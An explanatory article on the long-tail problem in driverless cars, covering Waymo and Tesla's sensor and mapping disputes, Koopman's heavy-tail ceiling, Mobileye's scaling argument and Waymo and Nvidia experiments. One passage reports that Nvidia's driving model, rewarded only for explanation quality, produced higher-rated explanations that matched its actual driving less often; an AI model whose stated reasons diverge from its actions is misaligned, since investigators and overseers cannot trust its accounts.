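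The same list explains most of Waymo's objection to a pure end-to-end model. Waymo built one, described in its research paper EMMA, by retraining a vision-language model to produce a path for the car instead of text. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that this approach drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary traffic but falls orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

Copying human drivers isn't enough to train a driving model. The model also has to practise, with rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Waymo needs a simulator for this practice and a program to judge the driving, which it calls the Critic. If the model accepts only raw sensor data, the simulator has to generate realistic images for every moment of every trip, but a model that can also work from a list of objects can do much of its practice without images. A scene with a hundred objects, each described by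 ten numbers, takes 1,000 numbers instead of tens of millions of pixels. The Critic can also use those numbers to measure specific things, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian.

Dolgov was still willing to call the jointly trained result end-to-end with additions. A fixed list of objects could lose information that nobody thought to include, so the networks also pass along their own learned representation. The clearest difference from Tesla is that Waymo's safety layer uses intermediate results such as the list to reject a path before the car follows it, while in Tesla's design they are auxiliary.

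Waymo also argues that improving a driver assistance system will not gradually turn it into a driverless one. It calls that route "a false summit" because a human supervisor may unconsciously handle unusual situations that a driverless car would have to resolve itself. Tesla could reply that supervised cars still record those situations and the human's response.

### The dispute over maps

At Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019, Musk called the detailed maps that Waymo and others used a "really bad idea" that made a system "extremely brittle", according to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*. For example, a car that follows a stored lane may drive into roadworks if a crew moves the lane overnight. Tesla had briefly tried high-precision lane lines itself and decided they were a mistake. Musk later called Waymo's technology "fragile", InsideEVs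 reported, and pointed out that it worked in only about 50 square miles.

To map a new area, Waymo has people drive sensor-equipped cars down every street while lidar records it in three dimensions. Software and staff then add information such as speed limits, lane lines and the positions of traffic signals. According to Waymo (2020), the maps include the stop signs facing cars that approach a junction from the side, so the software can tell that a driver ought to stop and react quickly if the car is coming too fast. The maps also help the software tell real driveways from shopfronts whose roller shutters and lowered kerbs make them look like driveways.

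Waymo answers Musk's charge by saying that a map is "another input", like a sensor. The software compares the map with the live readings, and if the road has changed, the car adjusts or takes another route and sends the change to the rest of the fleet. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Google's self-driving project, gave Musk a similar answer in 2019 in *Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams*. He argued that a car able to drive without a map can also make one, and that remembering a road is useful as long as the car can cope when the road changes. Waymo's current software generates a map of the road as the car drives.

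Treating the map as one input reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the software can still give the map too much weight. Suppose the map implies a 99.9% chance that a lane is open, and the sensors then detect a pattern of cones that is 100 times likelier if the lane is closed. The chance that it's closed rises only to about 9%, and the car may drive on. If the software had started with 95% confidence in the map, the same cones would raise the chance of a closure to 84%. Engineers have to set that confidence correctly both for roads that rarely change and for roads that have just changed.

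Musk's complaint about scale is much weaker than it was. Waymo opened to the public in four new cities on a single day in early 2026, and by August it was serving 15 US cities. Mapping every street in advance still suits a taxi service better than a carmaker whose customers may drive anywhere. Tesla has moved somewhat closer to Waymo's approach by starting to make its own maps.

### Who else combines sensors, and who benefits

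Most other large robotaxi developers use several kinds of sensor. Inside Autonomous Vehicles listed 38 sensors on the RT6, which the Chinese company Baidu unveiled in 2022. RoboSense (2026), a Baidu supplier, announced in March that Baidu's next robotaxi will also carry lidar. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, put its seventh-generation robotaxi into service in November 2025 with 34 sensors. Pandaily (2025) reported that the robotaxi's self-driving hardware cost about 70% less than the previous version's.

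| Robotaxi | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Baidu RT6 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Pony.ai, seventh generation | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Tesla | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Amazon's Zoox puts an identical pod of sensors on each corner of its vehicle. Each pod covers 270 degrees, so at least two pods cover every spot around the car out to 150 metres, as described in Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). Zoox also uses long-wave infrared cameras, which detect heat, and its own detailed map, according to The Robot Report.

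Agreement among these companies is some evidence that the extra sensors are worth having, since each would save money by leaving lidar out. It is weaker evidence that a driverless car needs them. All of these companies started when camera-based networks were much worse than they are now, and a company with a working design has little reason to risk removing part of it.

Waymo also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo recommends to regulators and the industry favour the company with the longest record and the most driverless data. Waymo has designed its own lidar for years, and in 2019 it began selling one to robotics and security companies. Tesla has the opposite interest, because it has sold millions of cars without lidar to people who expected them to drive themselves one day. Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than the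 human benchmark, but they used lidar, radar, detailed maps and a safety layer together, so the crash record alone cannot show how much each contributed.

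## The case that neither more sensors nor more computing is enough

A third group thinks that neither Tesla's approach nor Waymo's will close the gap. It includes Koopman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. They differ over how serious the problem is, but they share an argument:

1. A car may meet more kinds of rare situation than anyone can list.
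2. Each kind is so rare that the training data contain few examples of it, or none.
3. Learned software does not respond reliably to situations unlike its training data.
4. A sensor supplies measurements, and the car still has to work out what they mean.
5. So some risk remains however many sensors or computers a company adds.

The claims about rarity and learning count against Tesla's reliance on data and computing, and the claim about sensors counts against expecting lidar and radar to handle the remaining situations. Most of the dispute is about how much risk remains, which the conclusion leaves open.

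### Why a billion test miles might not help

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that runs into a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem that turns up. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and with luck fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles, the developer sees only about 1,000 of them. Fixing those leaves 99,000, and the car now goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of a million.

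Koopman called this limit the heavy tail ceiling. With 100,000 kinds, the share that the developer has seen after *M* billion miles is

1 − e^(−*M*/100),

which reaches one half at about 69 billion miles. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 300 years. Four million customers' cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover the distance in about a year and a half. That favours Tesla's large fleet, provided the cars recognise the surprises and save them.

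A developer can get some idea of which case applies by checking whether failures repeat. After 100 surprises, a car would have met only about 63 different kinds if 100 kinds were possible, but would almost never have met the same kind twice if 100,000 were.

The example assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 equal families, and that fixing one member fixes its whole family. Each family then turns up about once in a billion miles. The same test reveals 63% of the families, and the car goes 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. The ceiling therefore depends on how much each fix helps in similar situations. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of the position paper on the subject, Koopman accepted that generalising from recorded driving will help. Koopman was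 criticising a development process that relies on driving, failing and fixing, and argued that a safe car must also notice when it is facing a surprise.

Koopman was more pessimistic in 2026 because even the fixes had proved unreliable. A school district in Austin tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to remove, but calls this speculation. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because school buses are fairly common, as Tech Brew (2026) points out. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* covers the mathematics of rare examples.

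### One neighbourhood in Massachusetts

Most of the situations that worried Brooks in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017) were ordinary. They came from Cambridgeport, an area of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle blocks the road. The driver behind has to work out why it stopped. A gentle toot will usually move someone who is texting, and a loud one may shame a plumber into parking properly, but any toot is rude if the driver ahead is helping a frail person out of the car. If the vehicle is a bin lorry, it's best to take the next side street because the lorry will stop again every few yards, but it's better to wait for a parcel van, which probably won't.

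Lidar could measure each of these vehicles to the centimetre without showing which response is right. That supports the claim that more sensors aren't enough, but it is little evidence of danger, because a car that never honked and always waited would be slow and annoying without hurting anyone.

Brooks also described police officers who direct traffic with long series of gestures, and tow-truck operators who can't be sure that an empty car won't drive off while they are underneath it. On one trip Brooks reached a T-junction and found the only legal way out closed for construction. Rather than wait there indefinitely, as the law required, Brooks drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Empty cars would need a way to determine when to break the law, or they would queue up at the junction.

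In the comments below the essay, Templeton replied that developers already knew about almost anything a person could think of in a few months. They could put each strange event into a simulator, run a thousand variations and test every new version of the software against them. Remote staff could handle the rest. Simulation answers the claim that nobody can list the situations, because it can generate many that nobody has listed, but it works less well for a situation that isn't a variation on anything known. Brooks replied that they hardly disagreed, and that the problems would all get solved, but it might take thirty years in Cambridgeport.

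Brooks later encountered a similar blocked road in San Francisco, where he lives. In November 2025 a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of the lorry when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls walking at the car three times to hold it back before it turned round, probably on instructions from remote staff. He believes the car never detected the FedEx driver, but a bystander can't really know that, since the sensors may have detected the driver while the software misjudged what the lorry was doing.

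More sensors can still remove part of the remaining risk, even though they wouldn't have helped Brooks decide when to honk. Waymo's lidar detected a pedestrian in the Phoenix dust storm, and the car needed to avoid hitting that person however it interpreted the scene.

### How far learning stretches

Marcus said in a 2016 interview that driverless cars were "just memorizing things". A person who has seen few parades can still see a crowd in the road and decide to wait, but a car trained to recognise individual people might be confused by a crowd. On this view, machine learning works well only when a new scene resembles those it was trained on. Marcus repeated the argument in August 2023, the week after California let Cruise and Waymo run robotaxis around the clock across San Francisco. *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* noted that a driverless car had already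 got stuck in wet concrete.

Learned software can also fail when a familiar scene changes slightly. Koopman's 2018 slides show one system missing a person next to a light pole and a second person in front of a dark vehicle. Blurring the images caused further failures.

Those networks are old, and some of Marcus's examples have held up better than others. He conceded in 2023 that rain and snow had become less of a problem. He also suggested in the 2016 interview that a car trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might not cope in New York. Waymo now works in cities with very different driving habits, although it maps each one in advance. Its vision-language model learned about fires from general text and images, so it doesn't need thousands of recordings of burning cars, and "memorizing" no longer describes this well. But the argument only requires that learned software be unreliable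 in unfamiliar situations. Koopman adds that such software tends to be overconfident there, which makes it less likely to slow down.

Slowing down lets a car be safe without understanding what it has met. Koopman notes that people do the same when they sense that something is wrong and reduce the risk while they work it out. But Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a car that stops because it is unsure can block an ambulance or a fire engine, a problem that the usual definitions of safety largely overlook.

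A large-scale version occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm the decision. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo had designed for dark traffic lights and had coped with smaller outages, but it had not prepared for so many requests at once.

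### What driverless service has refuted

The shared argument can support either the strong conclusion that driverless cars cannot work as a public service or the weaker one that some dangerous situations will always get past whatever developers do.

Waymo's service refutes the strong claim. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The claim had looked plausible in January 2024, when the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) called the sceptics "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That order applied to Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024, while Waymo kept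 going. The two companies faced the same rare situations in the same city, so the argument from rare cases can't explain why only Cruise failed.

The weak claim still stands because no number of successful rides could refute it. It is also true of human drivers and aircraft, so it is not by itself a reason to keep driverless cars off the road.

Karpathy has taken a position between the two. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said self-driving was "not even near done" and described progress as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. Waymo had given him a perfect demonstration ride in about 2014, and a large public service took roughly another decade. Dolgov's estimate is more pessimistic, with effort increasing tenfold at each step.

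Other doubters argue that Waymo would run far more cars if it had solved driving. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but the estimates that Brooks cites add up to only about 1,800 cars in August 2025. The fleet has since more than doubled, to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). A small fleet was always ambiguous evidence, because cost and permits limit its size as well as technology.

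The doubters have a better point about Tesla, which had far more data than anyone else and still requires its customers to supervise their cars. That counts against the idea that scale alone is enough. Waymo agrees and told Axios that AI offers no shortcut, but it thinks AI combined with its other safety work is enough to expand.

### How much risk is acceptable

Templeton replied to Brooks, "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them." Humans fail in familiar situations too. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in Austin in which a robotaxi and three human drivers wrongly passed the same stopped school bus. The robotaxi had first asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active.

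Koopman accepts that the aim was never to catch every edge case. What matters is whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. The heavy tail ceiling doesn't settle this, because it limits how fast a car improves and says nothing about how safe it already is. Koopman offers a useful comparison for human drivers: the risk of dying in a crash is about the same as the chance of winning the Powerball grand prize with three tickets for every mile driven. That works out at

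292,201,338 ÷ 3 ≈ 97 million miles per death.

Suppose a driverless car never gets below one dangerous surprise every million miles. It is about as deadly as human drivers if one surprise in 100 kills somebody, and ten times safer if one in 1,000 does.

Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on edge cases, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned the standard they must meet is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. Meeting the higher figure would mean about 33 times fewer failures. Ong didn't say what the percentages measure, and iMerit benefits if carmakers believe the standard is high.

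Being safer than human drivers might not be enough either. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes an objection based on drug trials: a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds both sides compelling. The analogy is strongest for pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. But regulators approve drugs that harm some patients when the benefits are large enough and the evidence is good, so the analogy supports independent testing more than a demand for zero risk.

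Good evidence is also hard to get. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that every software update may make the miles already driven less relevant, that the roads keep changing, and that human crash rates vary too much to give one firm benchmark.

### Scoring the predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In the table, a service counts as driverless even if remote staff help the car.

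| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and restricted hours and weather | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in late 2020 | Slightly late, if suburbs count |
| The same in 10 major cities, over larger areas, with the cars also used by human drivers | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026; the shared use never came | Right |
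| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026 | Probably right |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within a service area in a major city | 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too pessimistic by about seven years |
| Service on every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct in mid-2026, about 18 months early. That was reasonable because Waymo was in 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger reported that it was preparing for about a dozen more, which would still leave it well short of 50.

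In doing so, Brooks agreed to count cars that get help from remote staff, which the original predictions had excluded. Applied consistently, that change makes the 2032 prediction look wrong. Brooks admitted in January 2025 that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of the prediction, but objected that it used remote staff and often wouldn't stop at the exact address. The objection about addresses still has some force, but the one about remote staff doesn't, because Brooks has now accepted remote staff for the 50 cities.

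"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right, since anyone can pick a late enough year. The 10-city prediction is impressive because it came within about a year of the event. The industry's forecasts did much worse. Brooks collected 20 predictions made around 2017 by executives and others, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none had come true.

Marcus gave no dates, but called the 2023 expansion in San Francisco an accident waiting to happen. He was right about Cruise within two months but wrong about Waymo, which was able to keep expanding. Koopman's estimate that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away" can't be checked before the mid-2030s, and even then only if someone has defined how much remaining risk is acceptable.

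## Whether more data and computing can reach the rare situations

Koopman's ceiling is based on the assumption that a developer can fix a problem after the car encounters it once, but a neural network may need to encounter it many times. In May 2026 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, two professors who help run Mobileye, published a calculation of how many encounters are needed. They concluded that collecting more driving data alone is far too slow a way to make a car safe. They identify a real obstacle but overstate its size.

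### How common scenes drown out rare ones

Their model is a small neural network that learns to choose between two answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Nine training examples in ten are ordinary scenes where both answers are correct, and the recording contains whichever one the driver happened to pick. The tenth is one of many rare scenes, each with a single correct answer. The network trains on one example at a time, and each example pushes its weights slightly towards the recorded answer. The calculation needs three quantities:

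- *p* is the probability that a training step uses one particular rare scene.
- *T* is the number of training steps.
- *d* is the number of values that describe each scene to the network.

To learn the rare scene, the network has to move one combination of its weights in the right direction. The scene appears about *pT* times and pushes the combination the same way each time, so the signal grows as *pT*. Ordinary scenes push it too, but their answers are random, so each push is equally likely to go either way and the pushes largely cancel. After *T* pushes, the total is typically about √*T* times the size of one push. Each push is about 1/√*d*, because an ordinary scene's effect spreads over *d* directions and only a small part falls on this one. The noise therefore grows as √(*T*/*d*).

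The network learns the rare scene reliably once the signal is at least as large as the noise:

*pT* ≥ √(*T*/*d*), which gives *T* ≥ 1/(*d* *p*²).

For a scene with a probability of one in a million, 1/*p*² is a trillion. If *d* is 1,000, the network needs a billion steps, during which the scene appears about 1,000 times. A scene ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps. The result depends heavily on *d*. If a million values described each scene, a million steps would be enough, and the rare scene would need to appear only once.

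Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get from one scene to the whole tail by assuming that the probabilities of rare scenes follow Zipf's law. If scenes are ranked from most common to rarest, the probability of the scene at rank *i* is proportional to *i*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The closer β is to 1, the more of the total probability belongs to rare scenes.

Suppose the network has learned every scene down to rank *i* and none beyond it. Its remaining error, ε, is the combined probability of the scenes it hasn't learned. Adding those up gives

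ε ∝ *i*^(1−β), so *p* at rank *i* is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)).

Putting this *p* into the formula for *T* gives

*T* ∝ 1/(*d* ε^(2β/(β−1))), or, turned round, ε ∝ *T*^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

If β is 2, the error falls as *T*^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much training. If β is 1.25, the error falls as *T*^(−0.1), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much. Ambiguous answers cause only part of this slowness. Even if the network could learn each scene from a single sighting, the error for a β of 1.25 would fall as *T*^(−0.2), and halving it would take 32 times as much training.

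Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua didn't measure β for driving. A value of 1.25 reproduces the slow improvement they attribute to language models, so the case for that value depends on whether they described language models correctly.

### When one rare scene teaches another

The model also assigns the correct answer for each rare scene at random, so a network that has learned a thousand of them has no better than an even chance on the next one. In real driving, what a network learns from one scene often applies to others. A car that has learned to brake for deer, dogs and horses has learned most of what it needs to respond to a kangaroo.

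If a thousand scenes, each with a probability of one in a million, all call for the same response, that lesson comes up once in every thousand steps, and the number of steps needed under the formula falls by a factor of a million. Koopman's ceiling rises for the same reason if surprises come in groups that call for the same response.

Some scenes do behave as the model assumes, because they look alike but call for different responses. For example, a pedestrian with a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a worker holding a loose one, and what the car learned from the more common scene could mislead it in the other. The real tail probably contains both kinds of scene, in proportions that nobody knows.

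Mobileye also conjectures that deeper networks would learn rare scenes even more slowly, because noise compounds from layer to layer. The noise may compound, but deeper networks are also better at finding what different scenes have in common, which Mobileye's model rules out.

### What the language models show

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) cite the "Chinchilla law", a finding about language models, as evidence that real networks improve this slowly. They say its exponents are below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 100^10 = 10^20 times as much data. For a ten-thousandfold cut, they give a figure of 10^40.

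The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how badly each model predicts the next piece of text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is a floor that remains however large the model and its training data become. The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and they apply only to the loss above the floor. Cutting the part that depends on data a hundredfold therefore takes about

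100^(1/0.285) ≈ 10^7

times as much data, which is ten million times and not 10^20. Even that may be too high. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software that fitted the original formula had stopped too early. Their own fit, to data they reconstructed from a published chart, has a data exponent of 0.366, which brings the figure down to about 300,000.

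Counting the floor as part of the error does give exponents below 0.1. For a model with 5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, the original fit gives a loss of about 2.20, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.30 depends on data. Ten times as much text cuts the data-dependent part to 0.16 but the total only to 2.06, an exponent of about 0.03. Extrapolating from the total makes no sense, because it can't fall below 1.69, so no amount of text could cut it a hundredfold.

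Even with the correction, scaling takes an enormous amount of computing, because the model has to grow along with the data to reduce the whole loss above the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the exponent for total computing as *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which comes to about 0.155. Reducing that loss a hundredfold therefore takes roughly 10^13 times as much computing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua got the size of the obstacle badly wrong, but they were right that a company can't achieve a hundredfold improvement just by enlarging everything it already does.

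### Scaling laws for driving

A language model's loss is a poor guide to crashes, but *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that Waymo ran on driving. Waymo trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, or about 5.6 million miles. Each model received five seconds of history, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

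The predictions improved steadily with more computing. The best way to use ten times as much computing was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also complain that most recorded driving is uneventful.

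Waymo then let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Models trained with more computing failed fewer scenes. This result is useful because several earlier studies had found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. Those studies compared models of different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale.

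The improvement also seemed to be levelling off. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the predictions and the simulated driving better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This may be partly because nobody can predict exactly what other people will do. Baniodeh and colleagues think limits of their experiment are a more likely cause, such as too little data and a simplified description of each scene. Dolgov expects the safety of camera-only cars to level off too early. Here the curve flattened for models that got their description of the scene from Waymo's own perception system, which uses lidar, so lidar doesn't prevent every kind of flattening.

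The same experiment showed that a model can also learn from watching other drivers, which is a cheap way to collect data. Ten miles of watching were worth two or three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff. Even so, if the figure for language models held for driving, a hundredfold improvement would take ten million times Waymo's 5.6 million miles, or 56 trillion miles. That is more than 15 years of all the driving in the United States.

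Nvidia, which makes the chips that many carmakers use, ran a smaller test for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company trained a driving model on sets of 100,000 to 2 million video clips. It measured error as the average distance between the path a human driver took over the next six seconds and the closest of the model's six guesses. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 clips cut the error by about 13%, from 1.016 metres to 0.880. Increasing it to 2 million clips cut the error by less than 1% more, to 0.874. The plateau might be specific to this model, which was small and was trained for the same number of steps in every run. In a separate test, a model 14 times larger had an 11% lower error.

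### Making rare situations common in training

If the number of training steps needed grows with 1/*p*², raising *p* helps far more than adding steps. Increasing a scene's frequency from one training example in a million to one in a thousand would cut the steps needed by a factor of a million. Most practical remedies raise *p* in some way.

The simplest way to find rare situations is mining, which means searching recordings for unusual scenes. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its cars was useful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a system called Omnitag to find the useful data automatically in video, audio and lidar recordings.

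*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving for rare situations. Fixed rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles with things like debris, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the road. People then checked the clips and kept about 30%, which left roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo published 4,021 clips of this kind for other researchers. Training on them raised one model's score on similar scenes only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10, though only about 2,000 of the clips were for training.

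Mining can't find a scene that nobody recorded and, like Tesla's triggers, it needs some idea of what to look for. Mobileye's Meteor system tries to work that out from the car's own mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing the traffic. A network might get this wrong every single time, and its average error would hardly change because the scene is so rare. Ordinary training minimises the average, so it does little about the motorcyclist. They propose minimising the error on the worst type of scene instead:

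min over θ of max over *s* of the average error on *G*(*s*).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *s* is a type of scene that somebody can name, and *G*(*s*) is a supply of varied examples of that type. Averaging within each type matters because the worst example is often a fluke or a labelling mistake.

Meteor starts with a failure and uses a vision-language model to suggest a cause. In one example, the model suggested that the detector missed people whose legs or heads were hidden. Meteor then searched an index of millions of hours of driving with phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". It tests the detector on the clips it finds. If the errors are much worse than average, it accepts the suggested cause and uses the clips for training. When there are too few real clips, a second system, Genario, generates artificial ones and can repeat the same scene at night or in snow.

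This is a sensible way to handle rare types of situation that recur. Mobileye, which has a product to sell, hasn't published any figures for how much it improves a car. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will probably never repeat. The car has to cope with those without any training on the scene.

Simulation can do more than data mining because engineers can run a rare scene as often as they like. Closed-loop simulation is the useful kind, because the car's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, but the test doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed it.

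Simulators also have trouble with unusual situations. Nvidia's simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. Nvidia also discards any failure in which the car has strayed more than four metres from its original path, because the artificial images become unreliable. That excludes many of the drastic manoeuvres an emergency might require. Waymo's simulated road users can react to the car. But Waymo bases its driver, its simulator and the Critic that evaluates the driving on one large model, according to Training Data's *20 Million Rides and the Road to Full Autonomy* (2026). If that model has never learned how a kangaroo moves, the simulator may not produce a realistic one and the Critic may not detect the error.

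### Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, doubts that collecting edge cases can ever be enough. He told Tech Brew that it was like "the game of Pokemon", and that new situations always turn up because the long tail is so long. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but still copes by reasoning. Olson thinks general vision software already handles strange objects fairly well, such as a disco ball being carried down the street. He considers human behaviour harder, and so is among those who see understanding rather than detection as the main problem.

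Vision-language models can bring in knowledge that driving data lacks. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 uses one to write a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then produces a path that is meant to follow from it. To measure the benefit, Nvidia trained two versions of the model on the same 700,000 clips, one with the explanations and one with paths alone.

| Test | Paths alone | With explanations |
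|---|---|---|
| Average error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Average error, hard scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Left the road, 75 simulated scenes | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user, same scenes | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

Explanations cut the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and by just over 12% in hard ones, as one would expect if reasoning helps most where examples are scarce. The simulated driving is weaker evidence. The share of scenes that ended off the road fell by six percentage points, a fairly clear improvement, but the rates of close encounters, 4% and 3%, differ by only one scene out of 75. Both versions drove practically the same distance between incidents that were the car's own fault.

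A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good action. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for the quality of its explanations, their average grade from another AI model rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of explanations that matched what the car did fell from 62% to 53%, and the paths got slightly worse. In one scene, the model correctly explained that the car should stop at a stop sign and then move off, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share that matched to 85%. A further reward for avoiding collisions and other unsafe paths cut close encounters to 3.7% of cases, from 6.9% before any of this training. Investigators should therefore be careful about treating the model's explanation as the reason for a crash.

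Explaining also added 70 milliseconds to each decision, for a total of 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation processor. A car at 30 metres a second covers about two metres in 70 milliseconds. Delays like this are one reason Waymo's vision-language model only advises the faster software. Nvidia has, however, let Alpamayo-R1 control a test car in city traffic, and reported that nobody had to intervene.

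### What the long-tail tests measure

Waymo's published clips have become a standard test for rare situations. For each clip, trained raters choose three possible paths and score them from 0 to 10. They take off two points for each safety or legal problem or late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path gets the score of the rated path it matches best, reduced if the match is loose, but never below 4. The test uses raters because the usual measure, distance from the path the car actually took, penalises a model for choosing a different but equally safe path.

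By late 2025 the best entry, a reasoning model called Poutine, had scored 7.986. It had been trained partly with this same score as its reward. A much simpler network that wrote no explanations scored 7.543, only slightly lower. Reasoning didn't guarantee a higher score, since another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 7.556, while two models of a different type scored above 7.7. The average can also hide terrible driving, because a model could average 8 by scoring 9 on four clips in five and the minimum of 4 on the rest.

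The test is also open-loop, because Xu and colleagues found realistic simulation of the sensor data too expensive. It uses only cameras, so it can't show whether lidar would help. Its scenes are only moderately rare. At a frequency of 0.03%, or about one mile in 3,000, somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about four such miles. The results don't show how a model handles something that happens once in a million miles.

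In Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), Dolgov said the main challenge is "building confidence" that the technology can handle any situation, not the technology's capabilities.

### The cost of the next nine

Karpathy expects each further nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, to take the same amount of work, while Dolgov expects each to take about ten times as much work as the one before. Karpathy roughly estimated in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years or so there.

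The two rules soon give very different estimates of the work required. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, one of the first goals of Google's self-driving project was to complete ten 100-mile routes without intervention. Going from one failure in 100 miles to one in a million miles takes four more nines. At Karpathy's Tesla pace, that would take about seven to ten years of steady work. If Dolgov is right, the fourth of those nines alone takes 1,000 times as much effort as the first, so a company has to keep multiplying its staff, computing and miles.

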